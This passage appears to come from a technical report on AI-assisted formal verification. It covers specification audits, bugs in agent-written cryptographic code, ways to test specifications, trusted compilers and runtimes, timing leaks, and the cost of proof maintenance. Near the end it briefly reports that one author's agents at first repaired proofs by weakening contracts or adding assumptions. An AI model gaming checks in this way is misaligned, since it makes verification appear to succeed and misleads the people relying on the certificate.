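CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if the model proves it equivalent to the reference. This test fails most obviously when the reference is faulty, but it can also fail when the reference is sound. For the 80 problems with sound references and definitions, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 but could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. Often the description allowed more than one reading, especially at the edges of the permitted inputs. For example, a description of `Max` might not mention empty lists. One author might then require the result 0 for an empty list while another leaves the result open, giving two defensible specifications that are not equivalent. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out the different admissible readings for the problems it had not yet matched, and only 15 of its 290 candidates matched the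 reference.

Equivalence can also hold between specifications that have little in common. Write P(f, x) if program f meets the model's specification on input x, and Q(f, x) if it meets the reference. CLEVER's theorem is

for all f: (for all x: P(f, x)) if and only if (for all x: Q(f, x))

Suppose P describes the largest element and Q the smallest, but both specifications mistakenly use "and" instead of "if … then". No program can satisfy either specification on the empty list, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every f and the theorem is true, even though P requires 7 for the list [5, 3, 7] and Q requires 3. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring, for each one, a program that provably meets it.

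### Two errors in fully proved security code

CLEVER's problems are programming exercises, but the same gap appeared in Philipp's SPARK collection. GNATprove had proved every obligation for the FrodoKEM and SSH code, yet both contained a serious error.

FrodoKEM, the post-quantum algorithm for agreeing on keys, hides a short secret message in an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. The standard defines three sizes, which put 2, 3 or 4 bits of the message into each of the 64 positions:

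- smallest: 64 × 2 = 128 bits
- middle: 64 × 3 = 192 bits
- largest: 64 × 4 = 256 bits

The agent's FrodoKEM encoder always used 2 bits. This is correct for the smallest size, where the code passed the official known-answer tests, which compare its output with published results. At the largest size, the encoder has room for only half the message. GNATprove could not detect this mistake because Philipp's proof covers only the absence of run-time errors, and an encoder that stores too few bits can still stay inside its arrays and never overflow. The known-answer tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

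A stronger theorem, stating that decoding an encoded message always returns the original, could also have exposed it. At the largest size there are 2^256 messages but only 2^128 ways to fill the grid with 2 bits per position, so some messages would have to share an encoding and the theorem would be false.

The SSH error concerned the keys that encrypt a connection. Each side computes them from four values: a shared secret K, a hash H of the handshake, a letter X that distinguishes the keys from one another, and a session identifier. With ‖ for joining values end to end, the standard and the agent's code differ in the order of two of them:

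- standard: key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- agent's code: key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Both versions hash the same amount of data and are free of run-time errors. When Philipp's program communicated with OpenSSH, the handshake appeared to work, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend on H but not on the keys derived afterwards. The two sides then began to encrypt with those keys, and the first encrypted packet decrypted to the wrong data.

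An interoperability test, in which a program communicates with one that other people wrote, caught the SSH error. Testing the agent's client against a server with the same mistake would not have revealed it, because both sides would have derived the same wrong keys.

Proving functional correctness would have helped only if the specification had the right order. The natural specification of this step is the formula itself, so an agent that misread the standard while coding could make the same mistake in the specification, and the proof would still succeed. Philipp concludes that people's main job is to compare the specification with the standard.

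### Ways to test a specification

#### Running postconditions on good and bad outputs

One way to test a postcondition is to turn it into a program and run it on outputs that are known to be right or wrong. VeriContest's check, called Post2Exe, works like this. A good postcondition accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. For the list [5, 3, 7], three possible postconditions for `Max` give these answers:

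| Postcondition | Output 7 (right) | Output 0 (wrong) | Output 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every element | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every element and occurs in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

If 0 is the only wrong output in the test, the middle postcondition passes, even though it permits a method that always returns the largest element plus 1. The test misses any requirement that its examples do not exercise, so a tester checking a security specification has to think of the attack first. In the Heartbleed-style handler with the reused buffer, a weak postcondition accepts a reply that contains another user's password, and the test exposes this only if someone includes such a reply among the bad outputs. For noninterference, a list of bad outputs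 is not enough, because detecting a leak requires comparing two runs.

Automatic testing can miss many faulty specifications. An earlier study that Sosso and colleagues cite tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs and flagged 18 of the 161 problems as defective, while the agents found 80 faulty references.

#### Standard test vectors

Official test vectors, the published input-output pairs used in known-answer tests, are useful because neither the programmer nor the agent chose the expected answers. One can run them on the code, as Philipp did, or on the formal specification, as Ho and colleagues did for SymCrypt, before anyone attempts a proof.

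The FrodoKEM error shows that the test vectors have to cover every size of an algorithm. Even then, they can miss rare cases. For example, the step in Poly1305 that converts the result to a single form changes only the five largest of the 2^130 possible numbers. A formal version of the standard that left this step out would pass practically any number of random tests, and only a test designed for those five values would reveal the omission.

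Interoperability tests reveal errors that stop two programs from communicating, as the SSH error did, but they can miss errors that only weaken security. A client that never checked the server's signature would still connect to OpenSSH, and an attacker could then impersonate the server.

#### Independent formalisations

If two people or agents formalise the same requirement separately, a failed attempt to prove the two versions equivalent can show where they differ. This was the most productive method in the CLEVER audit. Someone still has to decide which version is right, or whether both are acceptable readings of an ambiguous text.

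The method fails when both versions contain the same error. Few equivalence proofs succeeded against CLEVER's faulty references, and some of those succeeded because the agent's specification repeated the reference's mistake or used the same faulty definition. Two agents that run the same model are especially likely to misread a standard in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams.

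#### Expert review

Expert review is the only one of these methods that can check for an entire missing requirement, because a reviewer can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Half of the CLEVER reference specifications were wrong, even though they described only short exercises. In 12 problems, the error came from how Lean groups the parts of a formula, which a reader can easily overlook even if they understand the requirement perfectly. Reviewers of the Signal proof have far more to check, since it has 26,000 trusted lines.

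Agents can help reviewers find suspicious places. In the Signal project, they flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues based their verdicts on Claude's runs, which flagged 81 problems as having a faulty reference or helper definition. GPT-5.4 also flagged the reference in 76 of these, and Kimi K2.5 in 62. This agreement suggests that the flagged errors are real, but it does not show how many errors all three models missed.

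General theorems about a specification, such as Ho and colleagues' theorem that decryption reverses encryption, support the review, but they can hold even when the specification is insecure. For example, a "cipher" that returns the message unchanged satisfies that theorem but keeps nothing secret.

#### Reintroducing known bugs

If a specification excludes a bug, the theorem should be false when the bug is present. One can test this by putting a known bug back into correct code and retrying the proof. If a correct body for `Max` were replaced with `result := 0`, the proof of `MaxCorrect` would still succeed, which would show that the specification is too weak.

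Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the specification by putting two old bugs back into Signal's library. Machine-checked proofs that both versions were insecure show that the specification was strong enough to exclude these two bugs. Failed attempts to prove the versions secure would have been weaker evidence, because an agent can also fail to prove a true theorem.

But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known, so the specification writers may have had them in mind. The test can't show whether the specification excludes a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Teams could extend the test with little effort by making hundreds of small changes to the code, such as swapping two fields or dropping a check, and examining every change that doesn't break the proof. In Philipp's SSH code, every obligation would still have been provable after swapping H and X, which would have shown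 that no theorem covered their order.

### AI-drafted specifications

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up a larger share of the work. Most of the effort in the Signal project went into specifications rather than proofs, according to the DeepMind paper that Tom's Hardware quotes. The paper adds that once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove". Having agents draft the specifications too would therefore save a great deal of expert time.

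The CLEVER audit offers some support for having AI write specifications. Over three runs, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%), while only half of the human-written reference specifications were sound. The comparison favours Claude somewhat, because it had several attempts and the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues did, however, inspect Claude's work for obvious errors. The problems were also short and came with written descriptions.

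When a published standard exists, as it does for SymCrypt's algorithms, reviewers can check the draft specification against it, so it matters less whether a person or an agent wrote the draft.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run Proofcraft, are more sceptical. Inc. Russia reports their warning that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security. Most of the few errors in Claude's own specifications were missing constraints, which suggests how this could happen. A missing constraint makes the proof easier, so the developer sees a successful verification and has no reason to look further. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* makes the related point that formal code can itself be sloppy.

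The risk of a wrong specification is greatest where no standard exists. A hospital's rules about who may read which notes may be unwritten and known only to its staff. An agent that drafts the access policy then has to guess the rules, and a reviewer has no text to check the guesses against. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. This applies equally to specifications written by people and by agents.

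When there is no standard, existing tests can provide an independent source for the specification. For example, a test that compresses one file and checks that decompression restores it suggests the theorem that decompression restores every compressed file. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and describes its approach as turning tests into proofs. The resulting theorem covers far more inputs than the test, but it still covers only behaviour that the test's author thought to check.

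Companies that use formal verification still test their code. CyberScoop reports that Apple could not verify every aspect of its cryptographic library, so it combined proofs of the core mathematics with conventional tests. Inc. Russia cites Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, as saying that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further flaws in the code.

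Tests add the most when their expected answers come from someone who didn't write the code or specification. Philipp warns that if one agent writes both the code and the tests, the same mistaken assumption can go undetected in both. His agents also wrote the specifications, so a misreading of a standard could have passed both the proof and the agents' own tests. Official test vectors and OpenSSH, which caught the FrodoKEM and SSH errors, both came from other people.

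## What the proof assumes about compilers, runtimes and hardware

Even with the right specification, a theorem is about a mathematical description of a program, not the running machine that an attacker targets. Whether its guarantee holds on that machine depends on the translation into the prover's language, the compiler, the runtime library, the operating system and the processor. Each of these is part of the trusted base unless someone has proved it correct.

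### From SymCrypt's source code to the machine

Ho and colleagues list the assumptions behind their theorems about SymCrypt. Besides Lean itself, they concern these steps:

| Step | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Translation | Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, turn the Rust code into Lean without changing its meaning |
| Library functions and special instructions | The descriptions used in the proof match what these functions and instructions really do |
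| Calling code | Programs that use the Rust functions satisfy their preconditions |
| Compilation | The Rust compiler preserves the meaning of the code on x86-64 and 64-bit Arm |
| Execution | The operating system and processor behave as the compiler expects |

Aeneas cannot translate raw pointers or concurrent code, so people write descriptions by hand for the functions that use them. For example, SymCrypt clears private data with the function `wipe_slice`, and the proof relies on an axiom that this function sets every element to 0. If the real function skipped the last element, all the proofs would still pass, but part of a key could remain in memory.

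Special processor instructions need descriptions. Ho and colleagues wrote 133 descriptions, mostly by transcribing the manufacturers' pseudocode into Rust, and used axioms for 11. They reviewed each description against the manufacturers' documents and tested the transcribed ones against real processors.

A theorem does not cover calls that violate its precondition. For example, SymCrypt's `reduce` computes x mod 3329, and its proof covers x below 6,658. The function first multiplies x by 1,290,168 in a 64-bit word. If an unverified caller passed x = 2^44, the product would exceed 2^64. A Rust debug build would stop at this overflow, but a release build would by default keep only the low 64 bits, and `reduce` would return 14,297,938,034,688 instead of a number below 3,329.

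### Trusting the translation

Hax does a similar job to Aeneas but translates Rust into F*. Cryspen uses it to verify parts of its cryptographic library, libcrux. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) found several ways the F* version can differ from the Rust program or leave out what matters. *The Verification Facade* (2026), a summary from Symbolic Software, the firm where Kobeissi works, explains that Hax rewrites a program in 35 phases, none of which has been proved to preserve the program's meaning.

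Hax also relies on axioms for 113 operations, about 19% of its model of integers. The axiom for rotating a 32-bit word states only that the result is another 32-bit word. The ChaCha20 cipher requires rotations by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, but F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15. The proof would therefore miss an incorrect rotation distance, which the official test vectors would catch.

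Loops without a fixed number of passes caused a different problem. F* needs a quantity that shrinks with each pass, and if the programmer did not name one, Hax supplied the constant 0. F* then had to prove that 0 < 0, which is false, so it could prove nothing about what the loop does. Symbolic Software says the fix takes one line, and it reported the problem to Hax's developers before publishing.

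Symbolic Software also confirmed that, for plain arithmetic and loops with fixed bounds, Hax generates real proof obligations and F* rejects functions that violate their postconditions. Closing two other gaps, which concern references and the clean-up of discarded values, would require Hax to start from a later stage of the Rust compiler, as Aeneas does. Ho and colleagues check Aeneas's models of Rust's standard library by translating tests into Lean and comparing the results with those in Rust.

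Some projects write the model by hand instead. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules the Monad blockchain uses to ensure that accounts can pay their fees. The developers began modelling these rules in Rocq before anyone had implemented them, and found the first bug within a few weeks. They state that this proof covered only the model. They later proved that the C++ function that performs these checks is equivalent to the model.

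WhatsApp's code is not public, so outsiders cannot translate it. *From Specs to Apps* describes a program that monitors WhatsApp Web and Signal Desktop as they run and checks whether a formal model permits each cryptographic operation and network message. The program detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. But this method requires trusting the software that records the events, and cannot detect side channels, memory leaks or errors in code that did not run.

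### A buffer overflow beneath a verified zlib

Zlib is a widely used compression library, and lean-zip is a version that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompression reverses compression:

for all data of fewer than 1024³ bytes and every level: decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not give up on learning that the code was verified. It used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically altered inputs while other tools check for memory errors. Sixteen fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

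They did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ library that compiled Lean programs use. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. It calculates this sum in a 64-bit word. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum exceeds the limit and wraps around:

24 + (2^64 − 1) − 2^64 = 23

The runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow if its header gives the compressed size as 2^64 − 1 bytes. When the post appeared, the bug affected every released version of Lean 4, and a fix was pending.

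The fuzzers also found that a ZIP file with a declared content size of several exabytes could crash lean-zip, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. No theorems cover the code that reads ZIP headers. As in Heartbleed, that code relied on a length supplied by the sender, and it never compared that length with the size of the file. That comparison would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, although other Lean programs could still have triggered the overflow in the runtime.

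The theorem about compression could not have prevented either bug, because it covers only data that `compress` produced, and an attacker can send other data. For that data, lean-zip relies on the rules of the Lean language to prevent memory errors, and those rules hold only if the compiler and runtime are correct. The lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment.

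### Bugs at the edges of other verified systems

Earlier tests of verified software found bugs in similar places. In 2011, the developers of Csmith, which generates random C programs, used it to test the verified compiler CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The tests used about six years of processor time.

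Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems, including the key-value store Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most of the violated assumptions concerned the interface between verified and unverified code.

Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the HACL* library now consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, for example in code that handles byte order on processors the developers had not tested. The stubs make up little more than 1% of the code, so bugs have been far more concentrated there than in the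 verified part.

Libcrux contains more unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for public-key encryption. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes another of the nine, in which a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs returned to 0 after 2^32 messages. The library then reused nonces, which can expose the contents of messages.

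The other four errors were in specifications and proofs. One concerned a step of ML-KEM that turns a d-bit number x back into a number modulo 3329. With division rounded down, the standard and the libcrux specification compute:

- standard: (3329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
- specification: (3329 · x + 1664) / 2^d

For x = 0 and d = 1, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The Rust code followed the standard, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed. But the build system accepted the relevant module without checking its proofs.

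Bhargavan, who helped develop both HACL* and libcrux, had written that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. This specification error doesn't quite contradict him, since the Rust code was correct. But if Symbolic Software is right about the build system, users could not rely on the project's list of verified modules. The two companies are in open dispute, and most of these details come from Symbolic Software. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he writes that the projects differ considerably in how they manage these failures, for instance in documenting what they verified and in rerunning proofs automatically.

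### Verified compilers

A verified compiler removes a large program from the trusted base. CompCert's theorem concerns any C program p that it successfully compiles into assembly code a:

if p has no undefined behaviour, every observable behaviour of a is one that p permits

Reading outside an array is undefined behaviour in C, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for a program that does this. A proof about the source code establishes that undefined behaviour cannot occur, and a proof about the compiler then extends that result to the assembly code.

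The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports porting the current version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. The expert intervened 1,071 times, mostly to coordinate the work, and gave technical direction only three times. The port proves all 4,908 recorded obligations and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

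The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and wrote most of the proofs later. The first review of this translation found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The files had compiled without errors, so if the team had gone straight on to the proofs, Lean would have accepted 1,091 theorems with no content.

No theorem connects the port to the original CompCert, so Wang and colleagues compared the two by testing. Both compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs after all nine stages compared. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve each version while preserving its main theorem. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than those compiled with the original CompCert, and programs compiled with the improved Rocq version took 2.3% less. The researchers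 tried this only once per version, and the figures include differences that already existed between the two compilers.

CompCert4Lean's theorem starts after the C code is parsed and ends before the assembly code is printed, assembled and linked, so the tools for those steps are unverified and must be trusted. Because CompCert4Lean is a Lean program, running it also requires trusting the Lean compiler, the ordinary C compiler that processes the Lean compiler's output, and the Lean runtime, where the fuzzers found the overflow. CompCert4Lean compiles C, so it does not directly help projects written in Rust or SPARK.

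Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, used Claude Code to verify one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The pass gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes:

```
let a = g x in
let b = f a in
b
```

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 7,800 lines of proof over roughly 96 hours, guided by people who wrote none of it. It could follow the structure of a proof that had taken experts several months to write for a related pass. Paraskevopoulou's team had earlier attempted the new proof by hand but set it aside because it was complex and they lacked time.

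The theorem covers only programs that finish. Claude found that the earlier method for programs that run forever does not work for this pass, and proved a counterexample. This limit matters less than it would in a C compiler, because functions written in Rocq always finish. Other parts of the compiler, now called CertiRocq, still lack finished proofs. CertiRocq can produce WebAssembly or C, and the C output needs another compiler, such as CompCert.

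### Proofs about the compiled binary

The seL4 and AlphaProof Code teams avoided trusting the compiler by proving theorems about the machine code itself. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes another such system, OSS-Verify, which works on RISC-V binaries. It takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that passes test inputs to a library. The theorem is that the harness and library finish normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

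The proof covers only the calls that the harness makes. If another program calls the same functions in a different order or with other settings, the theorem does not apply.

OSS-Verify works on statically linked binaries, which contain all the library code they use. A proof about such a binary can therefore expose bugs like the one in Lean's runtime, if the harness reaches the faulty code. The operating system is outside the binary, so the proof relies on a model of how the system may respond to each request. OSS-Verify also needs a model of what each machine instruction does. It handles only single-threaded programs. The theorem does not apply to the same library compiled for Arm or x86, the processors in most phones and servers.

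### Timing and speculative execution

All the models described so far leave out how long a program takes to run. Suppose a program must accept a 16-byte authentication tag only if every byte is correct. It can compare all 16 bytes every time or stop at the first wrong one. Both versions return the same answer, so both meet the same functional specification.

But the second version takes slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker can try all 256 values for that byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next byte. This needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2^128, although the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out measurement noise.

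Secret-independent types rule out source code that branches on secrets, but the compiler can add such branches. Bhargavan acknowledges this problem in libcrux and notes that Cryspen does not prove the compiled program free of side channels. So developers also have to examine the compiled code.

The tool dudect measures running time directly. It runs a function many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs, then tests whether the average times differ. With average times m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs, it calculates:

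t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

A large positive or negative t indicates a leak. Suppose the averages differ by 2 processor cycles and both standard deviations are 50 cycles. With 1,000 runs of each kind, t is about 0.9, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 runs of each, t is about 8.9, which is strong evidence of a leak. A small t can mean that there is no leak or that there were too few runs. The result applies only to the tested machine and inputs.

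Valgrind is a memory checker that warns when a branch or memory address depends on uninitialised data. TIMECOP marks secrets as uninitialised so that Valgrind gives the same warning for them. This can catch branches that the compiler added, without measuring time. But TIMECOP examines only the code that runs during the test, and it misses instructions that take longer for some values than for others.

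SymCrypt's developers test the compiled code with fuzzing and symbolic execution, which explores many paths at once by treating inputs as unknowns. The tests target known leaks on x86-64 processors, and Ho and colleagues call this protection informal.

Speculative execution can leak secrets even when the compiled code is correct. Consider a program that reads `a[i]` only after checking that `i` is inside the array. A proof of memory safety succeeds because the program never reaches the read with a bad index. But a modern processor predicts the result of the check before it is known, and may read `a[i]` even if `i` is out of bounds. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the value, but by then it may have used that value as the address of a second read and loaded the data there into its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who measures which addresses have become faster to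 read can work out the discarded value.

The model behind the proof has no discarded reads and no cache, so the secret still leaks even though the theorem is true. To exclude such leaks, a proof needs a leakage contract, which specifies what each instruction may reveal to an attacker. Someone then has to prove that the program reveals no secrets under this contract and that the processor reveals nothing more than the contract allows.

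*Granite* (2026) shows how to prove the second part about a processor's design, including designs with branch predictors, the circuits that make such guesses. The Rocq proof removes the design from the trusted base. The contract, about 700 lines for part of the RISC-V instruction set, remains trusted until someone connects it to a proof about software. An error in the contract could not then invalidate the combined theorem, because the contract would only be an intermediate step between the two proofs.

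Users of a processor verified in this way would still have to trust the models of memory and the outside world, the definition of what an attacker can observe, Rocq's kernel, and the program that converts the design into the hardware language Verilog. They would also have to trust that the manufactured chip matches the design.

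## What certificates cost to check and maintain, and how widely they can be used

Anyone who relies on a certificate needs a machine to run the check, and people to read the specification and review the trusted base. After each change to the code or the tools, they have to repeat some of this work and repair any proofs that broke. AI has reduced the work of writing proofs, so the work of checking and maintaining certificates now matters more in deciding which software is worth verifying.

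### How long the check takes

In Necula's scheme, the consumer received a finished proof and only had to check its steps. Projects in Dafny, Verus, F* and SPARK usually ship hints instead, such as invariants and lemmas, and each recipient's solver has to search for the proofs again.

These searches are mostly short, because developers have to wait for them. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, collected 17,043 solver queries from six verified projects with 163,000 lines in total. Most of the projects limited each query to less than 30 seconds. The experiments used about 578 days of processor time on more than three million variants of these queries, so the average per variant was at most

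578 × 86,400 seconds / 3,000,000 ≈ 17 seconds

At that rate, checking all the original queries once would take about 79 hours of processor time, or two and a half hours on a machine with 32 cores. That is short enough to run the full check for every release. During daily work, developers can recheck only the functions an edit affects.

Solvers take longer when they must also write a proof that others can check. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, tested this on 4,086 Verus queries. Z3 solves nearly all of them when it doesn't have to write proofs, as expected, since the projects were developed with Z3. When it did have to write proofs, it solved 82.7% within 10 seconds and 97.7% within a minute. Sundance, a new solver that writes a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, solved 86.7% within 10 seconds and 90.2% within a minute. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with Z3's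 519,367. On a set of F* queries, however, it solved only 56.7%. For now, a project would have to rework some of its code or trust the solver when a query has no checkable proof.

Lean stores complete proofs, but building a Lean project from source also reruns the automation that constructs them. Lean's developers acknowledge that generating proof obligations in proof assistants has not scaled well. With Lean's default framework, the time this takes grows faster than the length of the program. In a test of their new framework, SymM, the time grew in proportion to length for programs made of up to 1,000 repetitions of a short piece of code. A Dafny-style verifier built in Lean had been about three times slower than Dafny. In preliminary results after it moved to SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

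Checking can therefore take little computing time, even for millions of lines. If Lean checked ten lines of proof per second on one core, an assumed rate, the 6.5 million lines about Signal would take 7.5 days on one core and less than six hours on 32.

### How much people have to read

The next table compares what people have to read with what the machine checks, using figures from four projects. The last column assumes that a reviewer reads 100 lines an hour.

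| Project | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof lines per line of specification | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* in 2017 | 7,000 lines of C | 800 lines | 23,000 lines, including code and specification | 29 | 8 hours |
| seL4 in 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 4,900 lines | 200,000 lines | 41 | 49 hours |
| SymCrypt | 16,680 lines of Rust | 2,827 lines | 125,000 lines | 44 | 28 hours |
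| AlphaProof Code | libsignal as machine code | 26,000 lines, including processor descriptions | 6.5 million lines | 250 | 260 hours |

The assumed reading speed may be too high, since SymCrypt's reviewers needed a few days for one algorithm. The rows also count different things. Signal's figure includes most of what people must trust, while SymCrypt's leaves out the descriptions of special processor instructions.

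Without a proof, a reviewer would read the code, so it is fairer to compare the specification's length with the code's. SymCrypt's specification is about a sixth as long as its code, but seL4's is more than half as long as its C code. For seL4, the main benefit of the proof is stronger evidence, because a reviewer of the C code can overlook a bug that the proof would exclude.

Some theorems are much shorter. Lean's developers show a four-line theorem about an AI-written version of zlib. It states that decompressing the output of `compress` returns the original data. The theorem does not require the compressed output to follow zlib's format, so a reader who wants that guarantee needs a longer specification.

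Reviewing the trusted base takes a lot of work at first, but projects can share the result. Once experts have checked a description of the Arm instruction set, for example, every proof about Arm machine code can use it, whereas a specification for one application can't be reused this way.

### Why an unchanged proof can fail

After an edit that doesn't change what the program does, such as renaming a variable, a solver may no longer be able to prove an obligation that is still true. Researchers call this proof instability.

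Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, explain one cause with a small example. The solver has to find a contradiction in three statements:

1. for all x: f(x + 1) > f(x)
2. f(0) > 0
3. f(3) < 0

Applying the first statement to x = 0, 1 and 2 gives f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts the third. A solver cannot try every x, so it applies the first statement to terms it already has, such as f(0). To avoid running forever, it also limits the depth of each chain of applications. Here f(1) has depth 1 and f(2) has depth 2. If the limit is 3, the solver can go from f(2) to f(3) and find the contradiction.

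Now suppose the query contains another rule:

for all x: f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)

This rule creates many new terms, so each use of it adds 3 to the depth instead of 1. The solver can now reach f(2) by using the first rule twice, at depth 2, or the new rule once, at depth 3. If it records depth 3, the step to f(3) exceeds the limit and the solver returns "unknown". The recorded depth depends on the search order, which a harmless edit can change.

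Z3 5.0 includes a more consistent way of counting depth. Cebeci and colleagues report that this change removed 94% of the switches between "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" in a collection of queries known to be unstable. Timeouts fell by only 2%, so proofs that sometimes take too long remain a problem.

#### How often it happens

To measure instability, Zhou and colleagues made 60 variants of each query by reordering its statements, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. They called a query unstable if the solver proved some variants but failed on a substantial share. With the newest version of Z3 they tested, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and 5.0% in the worst project. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

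A rate of 2.6% is enough to disrupt a large project. Among 1,000 obligations, about 26 would be unstable. Suppose a solver upgrade gives each of these a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. About five would fail on average, and the chance that none fails would be

0.8^26 ≈ 0.003

So developers should expect almost every upgrade to break something, even though 97.4% of the obligations are stable.

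The problem also affects other uses of solvers. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested queries from bug-finding tools and a solver competition, and found that 0% to 29% were unstable, depending on the solver and query type. Where they could measure the variation, harder queries tended to vary more. They used a different definition of instability and did not test program verifiers, so their percentages are not directly comparable to the 2.6%.

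#### Finding the cause

*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* attributes 78% of the instability to facts in the query that the proof does not need. These facts can be hard for a programmer to find. *Cazamariposas* describes a Verus lemma in a file that imports 27 other packages. The lemma's proof was unstable because of an unrelated function in one of those packages, and hiding that function's definition from the solver fixed the problem.

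Their tool finds what makes a query unstable by comparing a successful variant of the query with a failed one. It stabilised 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, usually by changing how the solver used a single rule. Programmers still have to translate these changes back into their source code.

De Moura created the solver Z3 before he started Lean in 2013. Lean's developers say solver proofs had been too brittle for verifying whole programs because minor edits broke them. Checking a finished Lean proof does not require repeating a solver's search, but the source text that generates the proof can still stop working when a new version of Lean or a library changes the automation.

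### An agent repairs proofs for a newer prover

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a maintenance problem at AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools. Ochem had proved some of the company's memory operations correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. He knew how to fix the proofs but kept putting it off because he expected the work to take several days.

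Ochem gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his original blog post about the proofs. After some discussion of strategy, the agent worked for about an hour and repaired everything. He then asked it to make the proofs easier for the prover, and it reduced the time limit they needed from 600 seconds to 120. The limit matters most when proofs fail, because the prover then runs until it reaches the limit. With 50 failing obligations, one solver on one core would take more than eight hours at the old limit and less than two at the new one.

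The agent spent most of its working time running the prover. This suggests that agents can greatly reduce the work of maintaining proofs, but this was an easy case. The code was small and already contained contracts and many intermediate assertions, so the agent did not have to work out why it was correct. Ochem is also AdaCore's chief product officer, and the company benefits if SPARK becomes easier to use. He has published the agent's changes, so others can check whether it repaired the proofs by weakening contracts or adding assumptions, as Philipp's agents did at first.

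Repair is harder when the program changes. A late change to seL4 took a person-year of proof work. Lean's developers report that proofs for SymCrypt now adapt as engineers rewrite the code for particular processors. They quote Son Ho of Microsoft as saying his team verifies code faster than it can write it. Less is known about proofs for code in which several threads share memory. *VerusWeave* (2026) introduces a benchmark for repairing such proofs because existing Verus benchmarks offer little coverage of them.

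Slow proofs can also delay updates. Apple has to be cautious about changing its verified cryptographic library because audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia. If an urgent security fix breaks a proof, a company has to either delay the fix or ship it without a complete certificate.

### Tying a certificate to a release

A certificate applies to one exact version of the code. If a developer changes a line after the check, users receive code that the proof doesn't cover. Projects therefore need a record that links the proof to the files they ship.

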